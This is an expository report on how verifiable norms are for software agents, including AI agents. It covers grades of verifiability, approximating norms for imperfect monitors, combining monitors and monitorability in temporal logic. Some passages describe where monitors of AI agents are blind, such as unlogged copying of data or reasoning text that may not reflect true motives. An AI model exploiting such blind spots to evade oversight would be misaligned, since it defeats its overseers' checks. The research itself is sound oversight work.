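# Verifiability of norms: which rules a monitor can check directly, indirectly, or not at all

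## Norms, monitors and the five grades of verifiability

A norm is an obligation, prohibition or permission that applies to the behaviour of an agent, which may be a person, a company or a computer program. The verifiability of a norm is the extent to which somebody else can establish whether the agent complied with it. For example, a shop owner can see from the till whether a cashier gave anyone a discount above ten per cent. It is harder for the owner to establish whether the cashier saves the better cuts of meat for his friends, and the owner could not verify compliance with a rule against resenting the customers at all.

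Computer scientists took up the question when they began to write norms for software. In a multi-agent system, many programs act in a shared environment, often on behalf of different owners, and no single designer controls them all. An electronic institution can keep order among them. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes it as a machine-readable specification of roles and norms, together with software that admits agents and applies sanctions. Researchers built an electronic auction house, Fishmarket, on this pattern. The 2026 paper also contrasts governing agents with checking building regulations. Software for building codes examines a design document once, before construction, but a population of agents that makes decisions every day has no such document, so somebody has to keep checking what the agents do.

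### The parts of a norm and of a check

Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum (2004), in *Norms in Multiagent Systems*, wrote norms in a small formal language, and its parts supply most of the vocabulary. Each norm opens with OBLIGED, PERMITTED or FORBIDDEN. Then come an agent and either an action or a state of affairs. A condition may follow, after the word IF, and so may a time limit, after BEFORE or AFTER. One of their examples comes from organ transplantation:

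`OBLIGED((allocator DO assign(heart, recipient)) BEFORE (time(done(extraction(heart, donor))) + 6hours))`

One norm requires whoever allocates organs to assign a heart to a recipient within six hours of its removal from the donor. Norms about states, such as the rule that a buyer's account may not fall below zero, work the same way.

Many norms bind only some of the time. A norm's activation is the moment when its condition becomes true and the agent comes under it. *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language* (2021) lists activation and expiration among the properties of any norm. A deadline is the moment by which the agent must have acted. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues call the time between activation and deadline the reaction time. They note that in theoretical treatments an agent usually has to fulfil an obligation the instant it becomes active, which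 is impractical because agents need time to notice and respond. An unmet obligation therefore becomes a violation only when the reaction time runs out.

Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues, in *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, noticed that some well-formed norms can never be broken. An agent can't violate an obligation to do something after a certain date if there is no deadline, because it can always still comply later. Nor can an agent violate a permission, since it does nothing wrong by not using it. When a permission in a rulebook seems to need checking, the rule to check is usually an unstated prohibition on everyone the permission leaves out.

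The monitor is whatever observes the agent and decides whether it has broken a norm. It may be a program, an auditor or a court. The events or states it has observed make up the record, which computer scientists usually call a trace or a log. Given a norm and a record, the monitor returns a verdict of violated, complied with or undetermined. Suppose surgeons remove a heart at nine in the morning and the allocator must assign it by three in the afternoon. If the record shows an assignment at two, the allocator complied. If three o'clock passes without one, the allocator violated the norm. If there is no assignment by noon, the verdict stays undetermined until the heart is assigned or the deadline passes.

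Other verdicts stay undetermined however long the monitor waits, because the record lacks the fact that decides compliance or holds it in a form the monitor cannot judge. These cases are why verifiability needs separate study. Formal work can assume that they do not arise. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018), which deals with conditional norms that carry deadlines and sanctions, assumes "a perfect monitor for each norm", meaning one that never has to return "undetermined". This simplification is reasonable in a paper about revising norms, but it removes any difference in verifiability between a price limit and a rule about motives.

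A monitor that must answer yes or no has to count each doubtful case as one or the other. In the simulations in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), a language model scores each AI agent's conduct as 0, 0.5 or 1 in each round. Only a score of 1 counts as a violation, so an agent that scores 0.5 in every round gets the same label as one that always scores 0.

### A clear norm that is hard to check

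Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues introduce the difficulty with an example from criminal investigations. A police officer should not have more sensitive or private information than the investigation needs. Both the norm and what counts as complying with it are easy to understand, but they point out that it is hard to determine when an officer has too much information.

To settle that, a monitor would have to know what information the officer holds and what the investigation needs. A criminal register can log every query, so part of what he holds is recorded, but the log won't include anything a colleague told him in the corridor. The investigation's needs are harder to determine because they aren't in the log and they depend on which lines of inquiry are still open, so a file that looked irrelevant in March may matter in May.

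Replacing the vague word "needs" in the example with a sharper rule may solve only part of the problem, because vagueness and lack of evidence are separate defects. *From Human Regulations to Regulated Software Agents' Behaviour*, a set of lecture slides by Vázquez-Salceda (2005), lists several ways in which a norm can be too abstract for an organisation to apply. Vague terms and actions that the organisation cannot directly control or verify are separate items on the list. The slides illustrate an abstract action with the rule that a living donor should consent to the donation of an organ. An organisation can make this rule concrete by deciding that consent means signing a contract, carrying a will or telling the family. The meaning of "consent" is then clear, but a conversation with the family may leave no trace that a hospital's computer could find.

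The officer's case is similar. Even if the police replaced "needs" with an exact list of files for each investigation, the log would not record the conversation in the corridor.

### The scheme of 2004

Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues responded by sorting checks according to two tests. They call a check verifiable if a machine can verify the condition or action from the institution's point of view, given the necessary time and resources. They call it computational if the machine can do so at any moment, quickly and with few resources. They use these tests to distinguish five levels, each with a guideline for the system's builders.

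The easiest norms to verify are *computationally verifiable* and pass both tests. An example is the rule that a user may appoint a regular user if he has full control of the register. Any platform with proper security already stores access rights, so the monitor only has to look them up. The guideline is to verify these norms whenever the need arises.

The next grade covers norms that are *not computationally verifiable directly, but by introducing extra resources*. For example, a buyer in an auction house must bid at least once before leaving. A program with only the raw logs would have to search every round of every auction to confirm this. If the platform keeps a list of each buyer's bids, or just a yes-or-no marker, the program can check immediately. Designers should therefore add the missing data structure or mechanism and use it to verify the norm.

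A machine could in principle check *non-computationally verifiable* norms, but the checks take too much computation to run on demand. The paper advises delaying them and compares this to "garbage collection", in which a running program reclaims memory it no longer uses. The system can look for violations when it has spare capacity, on a schedule such as every night or once a week, or at random, as airports do with passengers.

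More computing time would not help with norms that are *observable from the institutional perspective, but not decidable*. The example is an administrator's obligation to correct data in a register if the data are incorrect. The system can observe the data, and presumably a correction too, but it cannot determine without other sources whether an entry about a suspect was false to begin with. It is therefore hard to check whether the norm has been activated, but easy to observe the action it requires. The guideline is to delegate the check to others, such as people, who have the information or resources, and to delegate only what the system cannot do itself.

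The last level, *indirectly observable*, covers what the institution cannot observe directly. This includes an agent's internal conditions and reasoning, as well as outward actions that the system's sensors cannot detect, such as a secret message between two auctioneers. Builders should try to find other, observable conditions or actions that may help detect a violation indirectly.

The five levels are a practical classification. The paper does not argue that they cover every case, and it gives no procedure for deciding where a given norm belongs (the formal test that separates decidable norms from the rest comes from other work). It also does not classify its own example of the police officer. I think the most natural reading splits the example into two checks, which a classification of checks rather than whole norms allows. Whether a logged query was necessary is observable but not decidable,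 while what the officer learned in conversation is at best indirectly observable.

### What the monitor cannot see

The whole scheme rests on an assumption by Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues that the institution can neither observe nor control the internal state of the agents that enter it. They therefore treat the agents as black boxes. This is hard to avoid in an open system, where outsiders build the agents and bring them in. The institution cannot keep a forbidden action out of an agent's goals or add an obligatory one to its intentions. It can check a norm about what an agent wants, believes or takes into account only through what the agent does, if it can check the norm at all. Aldewereld and colleagues make the same assumption and also conclude that only observable behaviour can serve to detect a violation.

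It is less clear that the assumption is necessary for present-day AI agents, because many of them write out their reasoning before they act, which an overseer may be able to read. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* uses two monitors, only one of which reads the reasoning. The monitor that runs during the simulation sees only an agent's actions, because an enforcement system would plausibly see no more. The second monitor, which assigns the evaluation labels afterwards, reads both the actions and the reasoning from the agent's three most recent rounds. If a rule forbids bidding to drive out a competitor, the second monitor might find that purpose written in the reasoning, while the first would see only a low bid.

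A norm's grade of verifiability therefore depends on the monitor. An agent's developer may be able to check a rule that its customer cannot. Access to the text of an agent's reasoning weakens the black-box assumption but does not remove it, because the agent produces this text and it may not fully explain why the agent acted.

### Where the five grades depart from the 2004 list

The rest of this report also uses five grades, but they differ slightly from the 2004 levels. *Directly computable* corresponds to the easiest 2004 level: a program can decide compliance from the existing record, quickly and whenever asked. *Verifiable with extra resources* merges two levels, covering norms that need an added data structure or mechanism and norms that are too demanding to check at any time. In both cases, a program can decide compliance if given more records, sensors, time or sampling. A nightly check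 can find every violation, but late, while a random check misses any violation outside its sample. The merged grade hides this difference, which affects the choice of remedy but not whether a program can decide compliance.

*Observable but undecidable* and *indirectly observable* remain as grades, the latter in a narrower sense. The fifth grade, *unverifiable*, is for norms where compliance and violation leave the same evidence, so any verdict would be no better than a guess. The 2004 list has no such grade. Its guideline for indirectly observable norms is to look for telltale signs, which assumes that such signs exist. That may well be false for the undetectable message between auctioneers. If the message changes nobody's bids and leaves no file behind, a monitor looking for signs will find none, and the guideline offers no other method.

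Vázquez-Salceda seems to have noticed the gap quickly. The revised list in the slides of May 2005 groups three kinds of norm under the heading "Non-verifiable": those that are observable but not decidable, those that are indirectly observable, and those that are "Not verifiable at all". The last entry has no example or guideline.

Related work on electronic institutions addresses the same problem without adding a level. Aldewereld and colleagues concede that detecting a violation can be "totally infeasible" from the institution's point of view. They propose replacing such a norm with logically or morally equivalent norms that are easier to check, or with constraints that ensure compliance. A checkable norm that replaces an uncheckable one is a substitute norm. How much of the original norm it preserves is a separate question.

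Criado, Argente and colleagues, in *Norm enforceability in Electronic Institutions*, studied norms about events outside the institution's boundaries. In their example, an electronic market in water rights, a government norm requires every transfer agreement to be registered within fifteen days of signing, but a local norm leaves it to the parties to start the process. If buyer and seller both keep quiet, the breach stays hidden until a conflict arises. They propose a grievance procedure inside the market, through which other participants can report what the institution missed. This gives the institution indirect evidence of a hidden violation if it eventually hurts somebody who notices, but doesn't help with violations that no one is ever in a position to complain about.

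### An invented example: the hospital's purchasing agent

A made-up case will help compare the grades. A hospital uses an AI agent to buy supplies, and the agent runs on an outside software company's servers. The hospital's monitor is a program that reads the order book and the payment ledger, which list the amount, supplier and time of every order and payment. Supplier quotes arrive unsorted in a mailbox. The agent must follow six rules.

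| Rule | Provisional grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Place no order above 5,000 euros | Directly computable | The order book shows the amount of every order |
| Obtain three quotes before any order | Verifiable with extra resources | The quotes exist, but nothing links them to orders; an index would |
| Pay only for goods that arrived | Verifiable with extra resources | The ledger shows payments and no deliveries; a scanner at the loading dock would supply them |
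| Buy only equipment suited to the ward | Observable but undecidable | The order names the equipment, but judging whether it suits the ward takes somebody who knows the ward |
| Choose suppliers only on price and quality | Indirectly observable | The agent's grounds are hidden; a run of dear orders from one supplier would be a sign |
| Leave no copy of a bidder's prices outside the hospital's systems | Unverifiable | A copy on the software company's servers changes nothing that the hospital can see |

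The price limit is a prohibition without a condition, so it is always active. The rule on quotes is an obligation whose deadline is the order itself, so an agent with only two quotes hasn't violated it until it buys. The rule on copies is clearer than the one about equipment suited to the ward, but it has the worse grade because nobody at the hospital can look at the software company's disks, while a nurse can look at a bed and say that it is wrong for the ward.

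All six grades hold only for this monitor and this set of records. If the loading dock scanned every parcel into the ledger, the rule on deliveries would be directly computable. If the hospital ran the agent on its own machines and logged all outgoing traffic, a leaked price list might leave signs. And if the agent also had a payment card whose purchases never reached the order book, the monitor could no longer check even the 5,000-euro limit directly from the record.

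## When a monitor can decide a norm, and the nearest norm it can decide

The hospital's program could check the 5,000-euro limit until the agent got a payment card that bypassed the order book. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) gives a formal test that covers such cases. Given a norm, a monitor and a description of everything the agents might do, the test determines whether the monitor can always decide if the norm was violated. For norms that fail the test, the paper shows how to construct the closest norm that the monitor can decide.

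### Behaviours that look alike

The test needs a model of the possible behaviours. The model consists of states, each describing the relevant facts at one moment, and the moves from one state to the next. A behaviour is a path through these states. Every norm has a condition, a required or forbidden state, and a deadline. For a prohibition, the deadline is when the ban ends.

In this framework, a monitor is a finite set of yes-or-no queries about a state, such as "Is the car at position 2?" The answers are its only information about the state, so two states are indistinguishable to the monitor if every query has the same answer in both. Two behaviours are indistinguishable if their states are indistinguishable at every step.

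The monitor considers every behaviour it cannot distinguish from the one that took place. If all of them violate the norm, the verdict is "violated". If none does, the verdict is "complied with". If only some do, the verdict is undetermined. A definite verdict is always correct because the actual behaviour is among those considered.

Bollig's *Runtime Verification* (2026), lecture notes on the branch of computer science that checks systems while they run, expresses the same idea in terms of knowledge. Bollig says an observer knows that a property holds if it holds in every execution compatible with the observations so far, and a monitor gives a definite verdict only when it has such knowledge. He assumes that a model of the system is available. If the model leaves out something the agent can do, a verdict that looks certain may be wrong.

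The 2014 test checks only whether a violation has already occurred. It therefore counts the allocator who still has three hours to assign a heart as not in violation, whereas under the wider usage in the previous section, the verdict would stay open until the deadline. In this test, "undetermined" always means that evidence about what has already happened is missing.

### The speed camera

Alechina and colleagues illustrate the test with a ringway road on which cars may not exceed 60 mph between positions 1 and 3. At position 2, in between, a car goes at 60, 70 or 80 mph, and no other speeds are possible. The norm can take the form of a prohibition or an obligation:

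`After position 1, FORBIDDEN(at position 2 and going 70 or 80) until position 3`

`After position 1, OBLIGED(at position 2 and going 60) before position 3`

The same drives violate both versions, but at different moments. A driver who goes through position 2 at 70 mph breaks the prohibition immediately. He breaks the obligation only on reaching position 3, when it is too late to have passed position 2 at 60 mph.

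The monitor is a camera with four queries. Three of them establish whether the car is at position 1, 2 or 3, and the fourth establishes whether its speed is "60 or 70". The camera can therefore pick out a car at 80 mph, but it can't tell 60 from 70. For a car that drives through once, the test gives these verdicts:

| Speed at position 2 | Camera's answer to "60 or 70?" | What the driver did | Verdict |
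|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | Yes | Complied | Undetermined |
| 70 mph | Yes | Violated | Undetermined |
| 80 mph | No | Violated | Violated |

The camera never returns "complied with" for a completed drive, even if the driver kept to 60, because driving at 70 would have produced the same record.

Observing more laps does not help. Suppose a car goes round ten times and the camera reads "60 or 70" every time. The car may have gone at either speed on each lap, so there are 1,024 possible behaviours, and only one of them complies on every lap. The verdict is still undetermined, because the test does not count or weigh the possibilities, and one compliant behaviour is enough to block a finding of violation. A monitor that estimated how likely each behaviour was could go further, but it would then be using indirect evidence.

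### What makes a monitor perfect

A monitor is perfect for a norm if it can distinguish every behaviour that complies with the norm from every behaviour that violates it. The camera is imperfect for the 60 mph limit, but changing the limit, the camera or the set of possible speeds could make it perfect. If the limit were 70, the camera's one speed query would settle every case. If the camera had an extra query for 60 mph, it could enforce the original limit. And if no car ever drove at 70 on this road, the answer "60 or 70" would prove that the driver was going at 60.

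A grade of verifiability therefore depends on which behaviours are possible, as well as on the norm and the monitor's queries. The hospital's payment card changed only the possible behaviours. Someone could now make a large purchase on the card while the order book showed no large orders, so the group became mixed.

Alechina and colleagues prove that a monitor is perfect for a norm if its queries, joined by "and", "or" and "not", can express the norm's condition, its required or forbidden state, and its deadline. A monitor that fails this test may still be perfect, because it can sometimes infer from a sequence of states what it cannot query in any single one. For example, suppose a road has a 60 mph limit and two cameras a mile apart that read number plates and the time but cannot measure speed. A car that covers the mile in 50 seconds has averaged 72 mph, so it must have exceeded the limit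 somewhere. If all cars kept a constant speed, these cameras would be a perfect monitor for the limit.

Adding queries to a monitor can shrink the set of behaviours on which it is undecided, but never enlarge it. A new query can split groups of behaviours that the monitor could not previously tell apart. If all behaviours in a group comply, or none do, the same is true of its parts, while a mixed group may split into uniform parts. The paper states this result as an equivalence, but a smaller undecided set need not come from a larger set of queries. For example, a camera that can recognise 60 mph is better for this norm than one that cannot, even if the second logs the colour and make of every car. Choosing which queries to include under a budget is a separate problem.

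The test separates three of the five grades. If a norm is directly computable, the program already has the queries it needs and can answer them quickly. If it is verifiable with extra resources, somebody can supply the missing queries. An observable but undecidable norm depends on a query that a nurse can answer but the program cannot, such as whether a bed suits the ward. The test does not separate the other two grades, indirectly observable and unverifiable norms, from each other. Both leave mixed groups, and they differ in whether the evidence makes some members of a group more likely than others.

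### Weakening the norm to fit the monitor

When better queries are too expensive or impossible to obtain, a designer can change the norm that the monitor enforces. In an example from Alechina and colleagues, a university requires lecturers to return feedback by a deadline. Software can hardly judge whether feedback is proper, but it can check that a message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text for each part of the assessment. On a long motorway, how the norm changes depends on the cameras. With a few accurate cameras, the designer can replace the speed limit with a ban on speeding near a camera. Cheaper, less accurate cameras can cover more of the road, but the enforced limit has to change.

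They call the substitute an approximation if it uses only the monitor's queries and anything that violates it also violates the original norm. The best approximation is the one that catches the most violations. To find it, the designer replaces each part of the norm with a statement the monitor can evaluate, which can be done in two ways.

The inner approximation of a statement is true only when the monitor's answers guarantee the statement. The outer approximation is true whenever the answers are compatible with it. Take the statement "the car is at position 2 and going at 60". No combination of the camera's answers guarantees 60 mph, so the inner approximation is never true. The outer approximation is "the car is at position 2 and going at 60 or 70". (The paper prints the combination of answers for 80 mph here, but its own definition gives "60 or 70".)

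The two kinds of approximation combine differently for obligations and prohibitions:

| Norm | Condition | Required or forbidden state | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Inner | Outer | Inner |
| Prohibition | Inner | Inner | Outer |

In every entry, the agent gets the benefit of the doubt. An obligation or prohibition becomes active only when its condition has certainly been met. An obligation counts as fulfilled if the agent may have done what was required, and its deadline counts as missed only if it has certainly passed. A prohibition counts as violated only if the agent has certainly entered the forbidden state, and it lapses as soon as its deadline may have arrived.

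On the ringway, the condition and the deadline stay the same because the camera can identify positions 1 and 3. The obligation now requires a car to pass position 2 at 60 or 70, and the prohibition now forbids passing it at 80. With either norm, the monitor catches only drivers going 80, so it in effect enforces a limit of 70.

The proof that the method never reports a violation by an agent that complied follows the table. Suppose that the monitor reports a violation of the substitute obligation. The substitute's condition was met, so the original condition was met too. The agent cannot have been in the required state at any point since then, and the deadline has certainly passed. The agent therefore violated the original obligation, though possibly earlier than reported, because the true deadline may have come before the monitor could be sure of it.

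The method does not catch violations that resemble compliance, such as driving at 70. Alechina and colleagues want the substitute norm to be explicit partly because an agent that reasons about norms needs to know which ones are actually in force before it decides whether to comply. Drivers who learn that 70 goes unpunished may drive at 70, and this effect of substitute norms on behaviour needs separate treatment.

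"Best" also covers only approximations that are safe in every system that obeys certain background facts, such as that a car has only one speed at a time. An approximation therefore can't rely on the peculiarities of one system. If every car happens to pass a toll booth just before position 1, a designer could use the booth as the norm's condition, but a new slip road would then lead to false accusations. This restriction also rules out sound inferences from how a particular system works. The two cameras a mile apart can prove that a car exceeded 60, but neither has a query about speed, so the inner approximation of "speeding" is never true and the substitute norm catches nobody.

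In the worst case, the nearest norm that a monitor can decide forbids nothing. The hospital's rule against leaving a copy of a bidder's prices outside its systems is an example. None of the monitor's answers guarantees that such a copy exists, so the approximated prohibition doesn't let it accuse even a guilty agent. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) notes that anything can be monitored if monitors only have to avoid contradicting the specification. Since such a monitor may never give a verdict, the paper suggests that a worthwhile one should reach a verdict on at least some finite execution. The speed camera meets that standard because it can reach a verdict on drivers at 80.

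### The cost of finding the approximation

The method examines every combination of answers, and the number of combinations doubles with each added query. The camera's four queries give 16 combinations, but only four can occur on the ringway. Twenty queries give about a million combinations, and forty give about 1.1 trillion.

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this difficulty in general. Alechina and colleagues prove that norm approximation is at least as hard as finding an interpolant, a well-known problem in logic. If one statement implies another, an interpolant is a statement that follows from the first, implies the second, and uses only terms that appear in both. For example, "the order exceeds 5,000 euros and the supplier is new" implies "the order exceeds 5,000 euros or the ward is closed", and "the order exceeds 5,000 euros" is an interpolant.

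The proof treats the shared terms as a monitor's queries. The outer approximation of the first statement is then the strongest consequence of that statement that can be expressed with these queries. This approximation must imply the second statement, so it is an interpolant, and any method that approximates norms can also find interpolants. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, some interpolants are exponentially longer than the statements they connect, so the best substitute for some norms may be too long to write down.

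This worst-case result applies to designing the norm rather than monitoring it. Once the designer has the substitute, the monitor reads the record once and stores only whether the norm is currently active. Norms that involve few queries, like the speed limit, are easy to approximate. For a large monitor, the designer can use inner and outer approximations that are not the best available. The proof that nobody is falsely accused still holds, but the resulting norm will miss more violations.

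### Combining monitors

Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, had earlier taken the opposite approach, keeping the norm as it is and combining monitors until the monitors together can decide it. In their framework, a norm is a set of acceptable behaviours, so it does not need a condition or a deadline. A monitor assigns to each behaviour a set of candidates, which are all the behaviours consistent with what it observed. Combining two monitors keeps only the candidates that both allow.

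In their smallest example, a norm requires exactly one of two facts to hold. The facts could be that a first guard is on duty and that a second guard is on duty, with a separate camera for each. If the first camera shows its guard at his post, the norm is violated if the second guard is also there and met if he is absent. If the first guard is missing, the reverse is true. So neither camera can decide any case alone. Together they decide every case, so a designer who tested each one separately would have rejected both.

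A single sensor that reports only whether both guards are present cannot replace the two cameras, because when it reports that they are not, it cannot distinguish one guard from none.

Bulling and colleagues give the example of a road bottleneck that two cars approach from opposite sides. The car from the right has priority, and the two must never be on the bottleneck at once. A monitor that checks which car gets through first catches a left-hand car that pushes ahead, but it misses the case in which both cars enter and leave together. Their solution combines three simple monitors. When the left-hand car enters, one checks whether the other car is waiting, one whether it is already on the bottleneck, and one whether it is entering too. None is enough alone, but together they detect every violation with no false positives.

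For this to work, the monitors must pool their observations, not just their conclusions. Bollig describes an arrangement in which several observers reach conclusions separately and the system raises an alarm once any one of them is certain. With the two guards, it would never raise an alarm, because neither camera's observations are ever conclusive. In *A Model for Collaborative Runtime Verification*, Testerink, Bulling and Dastani later developed the cooperative version, in which networked monitors with local views share information.

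Bulling and colleagues also prove that checking whether a combination of monitors is good enough is PSPACE-complete. A computer can do it with a reasonable amount of memory, but any known method may need exponential time. Finding out whether a good enough combination can be selected from a stock of monitors has the same complexity. Model checking, a standard technique for verifying system designs, is also PSPACE-complete for norms of this type.

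Combining monitors cannot produce a distinction that none of them makes. Ten cameras that cannot tell 60 from 70 mph, and that record no timings that could be used to calculate speed, are no better than one. A designer should therefore combine the available monitors first and weaken the norm only if mixed groups remain.

### When waiting helps

An overseer cannot learn from a verdict of "undetermined" whether to expect the missing evidence to turn up later. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) provides a finer set of verdicts that makes this clear. Its case study is a simulated rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste and sometimes can't distinguish a cut in a barrel from a rust stain. A standard monitor treats any fact absent from the record as false, so it would treat an unidentified cut as nonexistent. Ferrando and Malvone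 instead give each fact separate markers for "true" and "false", and the record contains neither when the monitor cannot determine which applies.

Ferrando and Malvone's monitor can return six verdicts. Two are definite, and they prove that a monitor with full information would agree with both. The other four indicate whether future events could still settle the question either way, only in favour of compliance, only in favour of violation, or not at all. In the last case waiting is pointless, so the overseer should look for another source of information. They also propose a "rational" monitor that can manage what is visible to it while it runs.

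Bollig's notes give a condition under which waiting is certain to help. In the problem called diagnosis, a fault is invisible when it occurs, and a diagnoser must report it within a fixed number of steps without raising false alarms. For example, if the hospital's agent pays for goods that never arrived, the ledger doesn't show it that day, but a stocktake at the end of the month may. Bollig proves that a diagnoser exists exactly when every faulty behaviour can be told apart from every fault-free one after the permitted delay. A program can check this condition efficiently, given a finite model of the system and a fixed delay.

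Opacity is the opposite of diagnosis. A secret event is opaque if the observer can never know that it has happened, because every behaviour that contains it looks the same as one that does not. Privacy engineers try to make some events opaque, such as the opening of a confidential file. An overseer can never prove an opaque violation, however long they wait.

### Which error to rule out

Alechina and colleagues rule out false accusations so that no agent is "punished unfairly" for a violation it did not commit. This priority is reasonable for speeding fines, but less obviously right where a violation could kill somebody and a false alarm leads only to a telephone call.

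A designer who worries more about missed violations can swap "inner" and "outer" throughout the table, so that every real violation also violates the substitute norm. The paper does not work out this alternative, but it follows from the same definitions. The substitute becomes active whenever its condition may have been met. An obligation counts as fulfilled only if the agent has certainly done what was required, and a prohibition counts as broken if the agent may have entered the forbidden state.

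Under this policy, the monitor accuses every car on the ringway. If the answer for a car at position 2 is "60 or 70", the car may be going at 70, and if the answer is "no", it is going at 80, so the prohibition becomes a ban on passing position 2 at all. Fining drivers on this basis would be absurd. Using an accusation only to trigger a second look makes more sense, but the police would have to check every car again.

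The two policies would work well together if the camera were slightly better. Suppose that cars can also drive at 50 mph and that the camera recognises this speed. We can then use the strict norm to clear the drivers at 50 and the lenient norm to convict those at 80, which leaves only the drivers at 60 and 70 for somebody else to examine. For runtime verification, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2021) define an optimal monitor as one that verifies the best monitorable approximation of a specification, from below or from above. Their procedure can use prior knowledge about the system.

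Whichever error the designer rules out, the guarantee assumes that the monitor's readings are correct. A camera that occasionally reads 60 as 80 will flag careful drivers even under the lenient norm. If the designer knows that the camera is wrong by at most 10 mph, he can enlarge the groups of behaviours that count as indistinguishable to allow for the error. A reading of 80 then means a speed of 70 or 80, both violations, while a reading of 70 does not prove a violation because the driver could have been doing 60.

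Errors can also arise between the system and the monitor. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) presents a logic for records in which messages have been lost, repeated, corrupted or put in the wrong order. The paper mentions that messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order. The logic can express questions such as which properties are immune to a given kind of disturbance.

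The answer varies from norm to norm, as the hospital's rules show. Reordering the log does not affect the 5,000-euro limit, because an order is too large wherever it appears. Reordering can affect the rule that three quotes must precede an order. If an order over the limit is missing from the log, the monitor misses a violation. If a quote is missing, an agent that obtained all three appears to have obtained only two, and the monitor reports a violation that did not occur.

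## Norms a program can check directly from the record

A norm takes very little work to check if the monitor has a complete record and can query everything the norm mentions. Suppose the hospital gives its purchasing agent a seventh rule: after ordering from a supplier, the agent must pay that supplier before the books close at the end of the month. The order book and the ledger show every order, payment and closing date, so a program can check this rule from those records alone.

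### One flag and one pass through the record

Alechina and colleagues give a short algorithm for obligations with a condition, a required state and a deadline. The monitor stores a single yes-or-no flag, which shows whether the agent currently owes anything. The flag starts in the "off" position. The monitor then goes through the record one state at a time and takes these steps in each:

1. If the condition is true, switch the flag on.
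2. If the flag is on, the deadline has arrived and the required state does not hold, report a violation and stop.
3. Otherwise, if the flag is on and the required state holds, switch the flag off.

Here is a run on the hospital's records for a supplier of gloves:

| Date | Entry | Flag afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Order to the glove supplier | On | Obligation activated |
| 12 March | Order to another supplier | On | Wait |
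| 20 March | Payment to the glove supplier | Off | Obligation discharged |
| 31 March | Books close | Off | Nothing owed |
| 8 April | Order to the glove supplier | On | Obligation activated |
| 30 April | Books close | On | Violation |

This check takes time proportional to the length of the record and stores only one flag. Checking an arbitrary formula about the past also takes linear time, but the memory it needs grows with the length of the formula. Alechina and colleagues doubt that this difference matters much in practice.

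For a prohibition, the monitor reports a violation if the forbidden state occurs while the flag is on and before the deadline, and it switches the flag off at the deadline. The 5,000-euro limit is always active, so the program needs no flag and only has to compare each order with the limit.

If the record ends while the flag is on, the algorithm returns "no violation", the same answer it gives for an agent that has paid. A designer who wants to report open obligations as undetermined can check the flag when the record ends.

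A single flag is not enough when obligations of the same kind overlap. Suppose the agent orders gloves on 3 March and again on 5 March, then pays for only one order. The payment switches the flag off, and the monitor reports no violation at the end of the month. If the hospital wants the agent to pay for each order, the program needs a flag for each order. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) discusses monitoring tools that work this way, creating a separate monitor for every combination of values. The large number of monitors is the main source of overhead.

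The algorithm also cannot count repeated states, since Alechina and colleagues show that duplicating states in a record preserves the violations of these norms. This is useful if a log sometimes contains duplicates, but it means that "obtain three quotes" fits the format only if each state already contains the number of quotes so far.

### Verdicts that no later event can overturn

Even a monitor that observes every event has a record only of the past, and most norms also apply to what the agent does next. What the record can prove therefore depends partly on how a norm applies over time. Bollig isolates this effect by assuming that a single observer sees everything and that any sequence of events could follow. A definite verdict must then hold however the record continues.

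A *safety norm* is a norm whose violations can always be proved from a finite record. Every behaviour that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can make compliant. The 5,000-euro limit is a safety norm. An order for 6,000 euros proves a violation, whatever orders follow, but ten years of small orders do not prove compliance, because the next order may be too large.

Every behaviour that complies with a *co-safety norm* has a finite beginning that guarantees compliance whatever happens next, so a finite record can always prove compliance. For example, a rule may require the agent to file a purchasing plan at some point. Once the agent has filed one, an operator could switch the monitor off, as *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Bauer, 2010) suggests for monitors that have confirmed a desired behaviour. If the agent has not filed a plan, no finite record can prove a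 violation, because it may still file one later.

Bollig defines a norm as *monitorable* if every finite record has some continuation that would lead to a definite verdict, though the agent may never produce that continuation.

Bollig classifies formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), a standard language for the order of events with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". These are hospital versions of six of the formulas, with each day as one step:

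| Norm | Safety | Co-safety | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never place an order above 5,000 euros | Yes | No | Yes |
| File a purchasing plan at some point | No | Yes | Yes |
| Place no order tomorrow | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never exceed 5,000 euros, or else file a report at some point | No | No | Yes |
| Compare prices again and again, without end | No | No | No |
| From some day on, buy only from local suppliers | No | No | No |

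The lecture notes summarise the relations between the classes in one line:

`Safety ∪ Co-safety ⊊ Monitorable ⊊ LTL`

Every safety or co-safety norm is monitorable. Some monitorable norms are neither, and LTL can also express norms that are not monitorable. The rule that an agent must either stay within the limit or file a report is monitorable but neither safety nor co-safety. An agent that exceeds the limit and never files a report breaks the rule, but no finite record proves this because the agent could still file one. An agent that stays within the limit and never files a report complies, but no finite record proves this because the agent could still exceed the limit. The rule is monitorable because the agent can always file a report, which would prove compliance.

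No record could ever prove a violation of that rule, so calling a norm "monitorable" doesn't tell an overseer whether a monitor can catch violations. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed dividing monitorable norms into those for which a monitor can prove only compliance, only violation, or either. One of their examples requires a software component that has registered for an event to unregister eventually. Code written to raise an alarm when this rule is violated will never run. Their tool, Monic, classifies norms automatically, and they tested it on 97 standard LTL patterns and six formulas of their own.

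### "Every request is eventually answered"

Aldewereld and colleagues observed that an agent cannot violate an obligation that has no deadline. A record can still prove that the agent fulfilled such an obligation if it arises only once, as when a single reply fulfills a duty to answer one letter. If the duty arises again with every new letter, the record can prove neither violation nor compliance.

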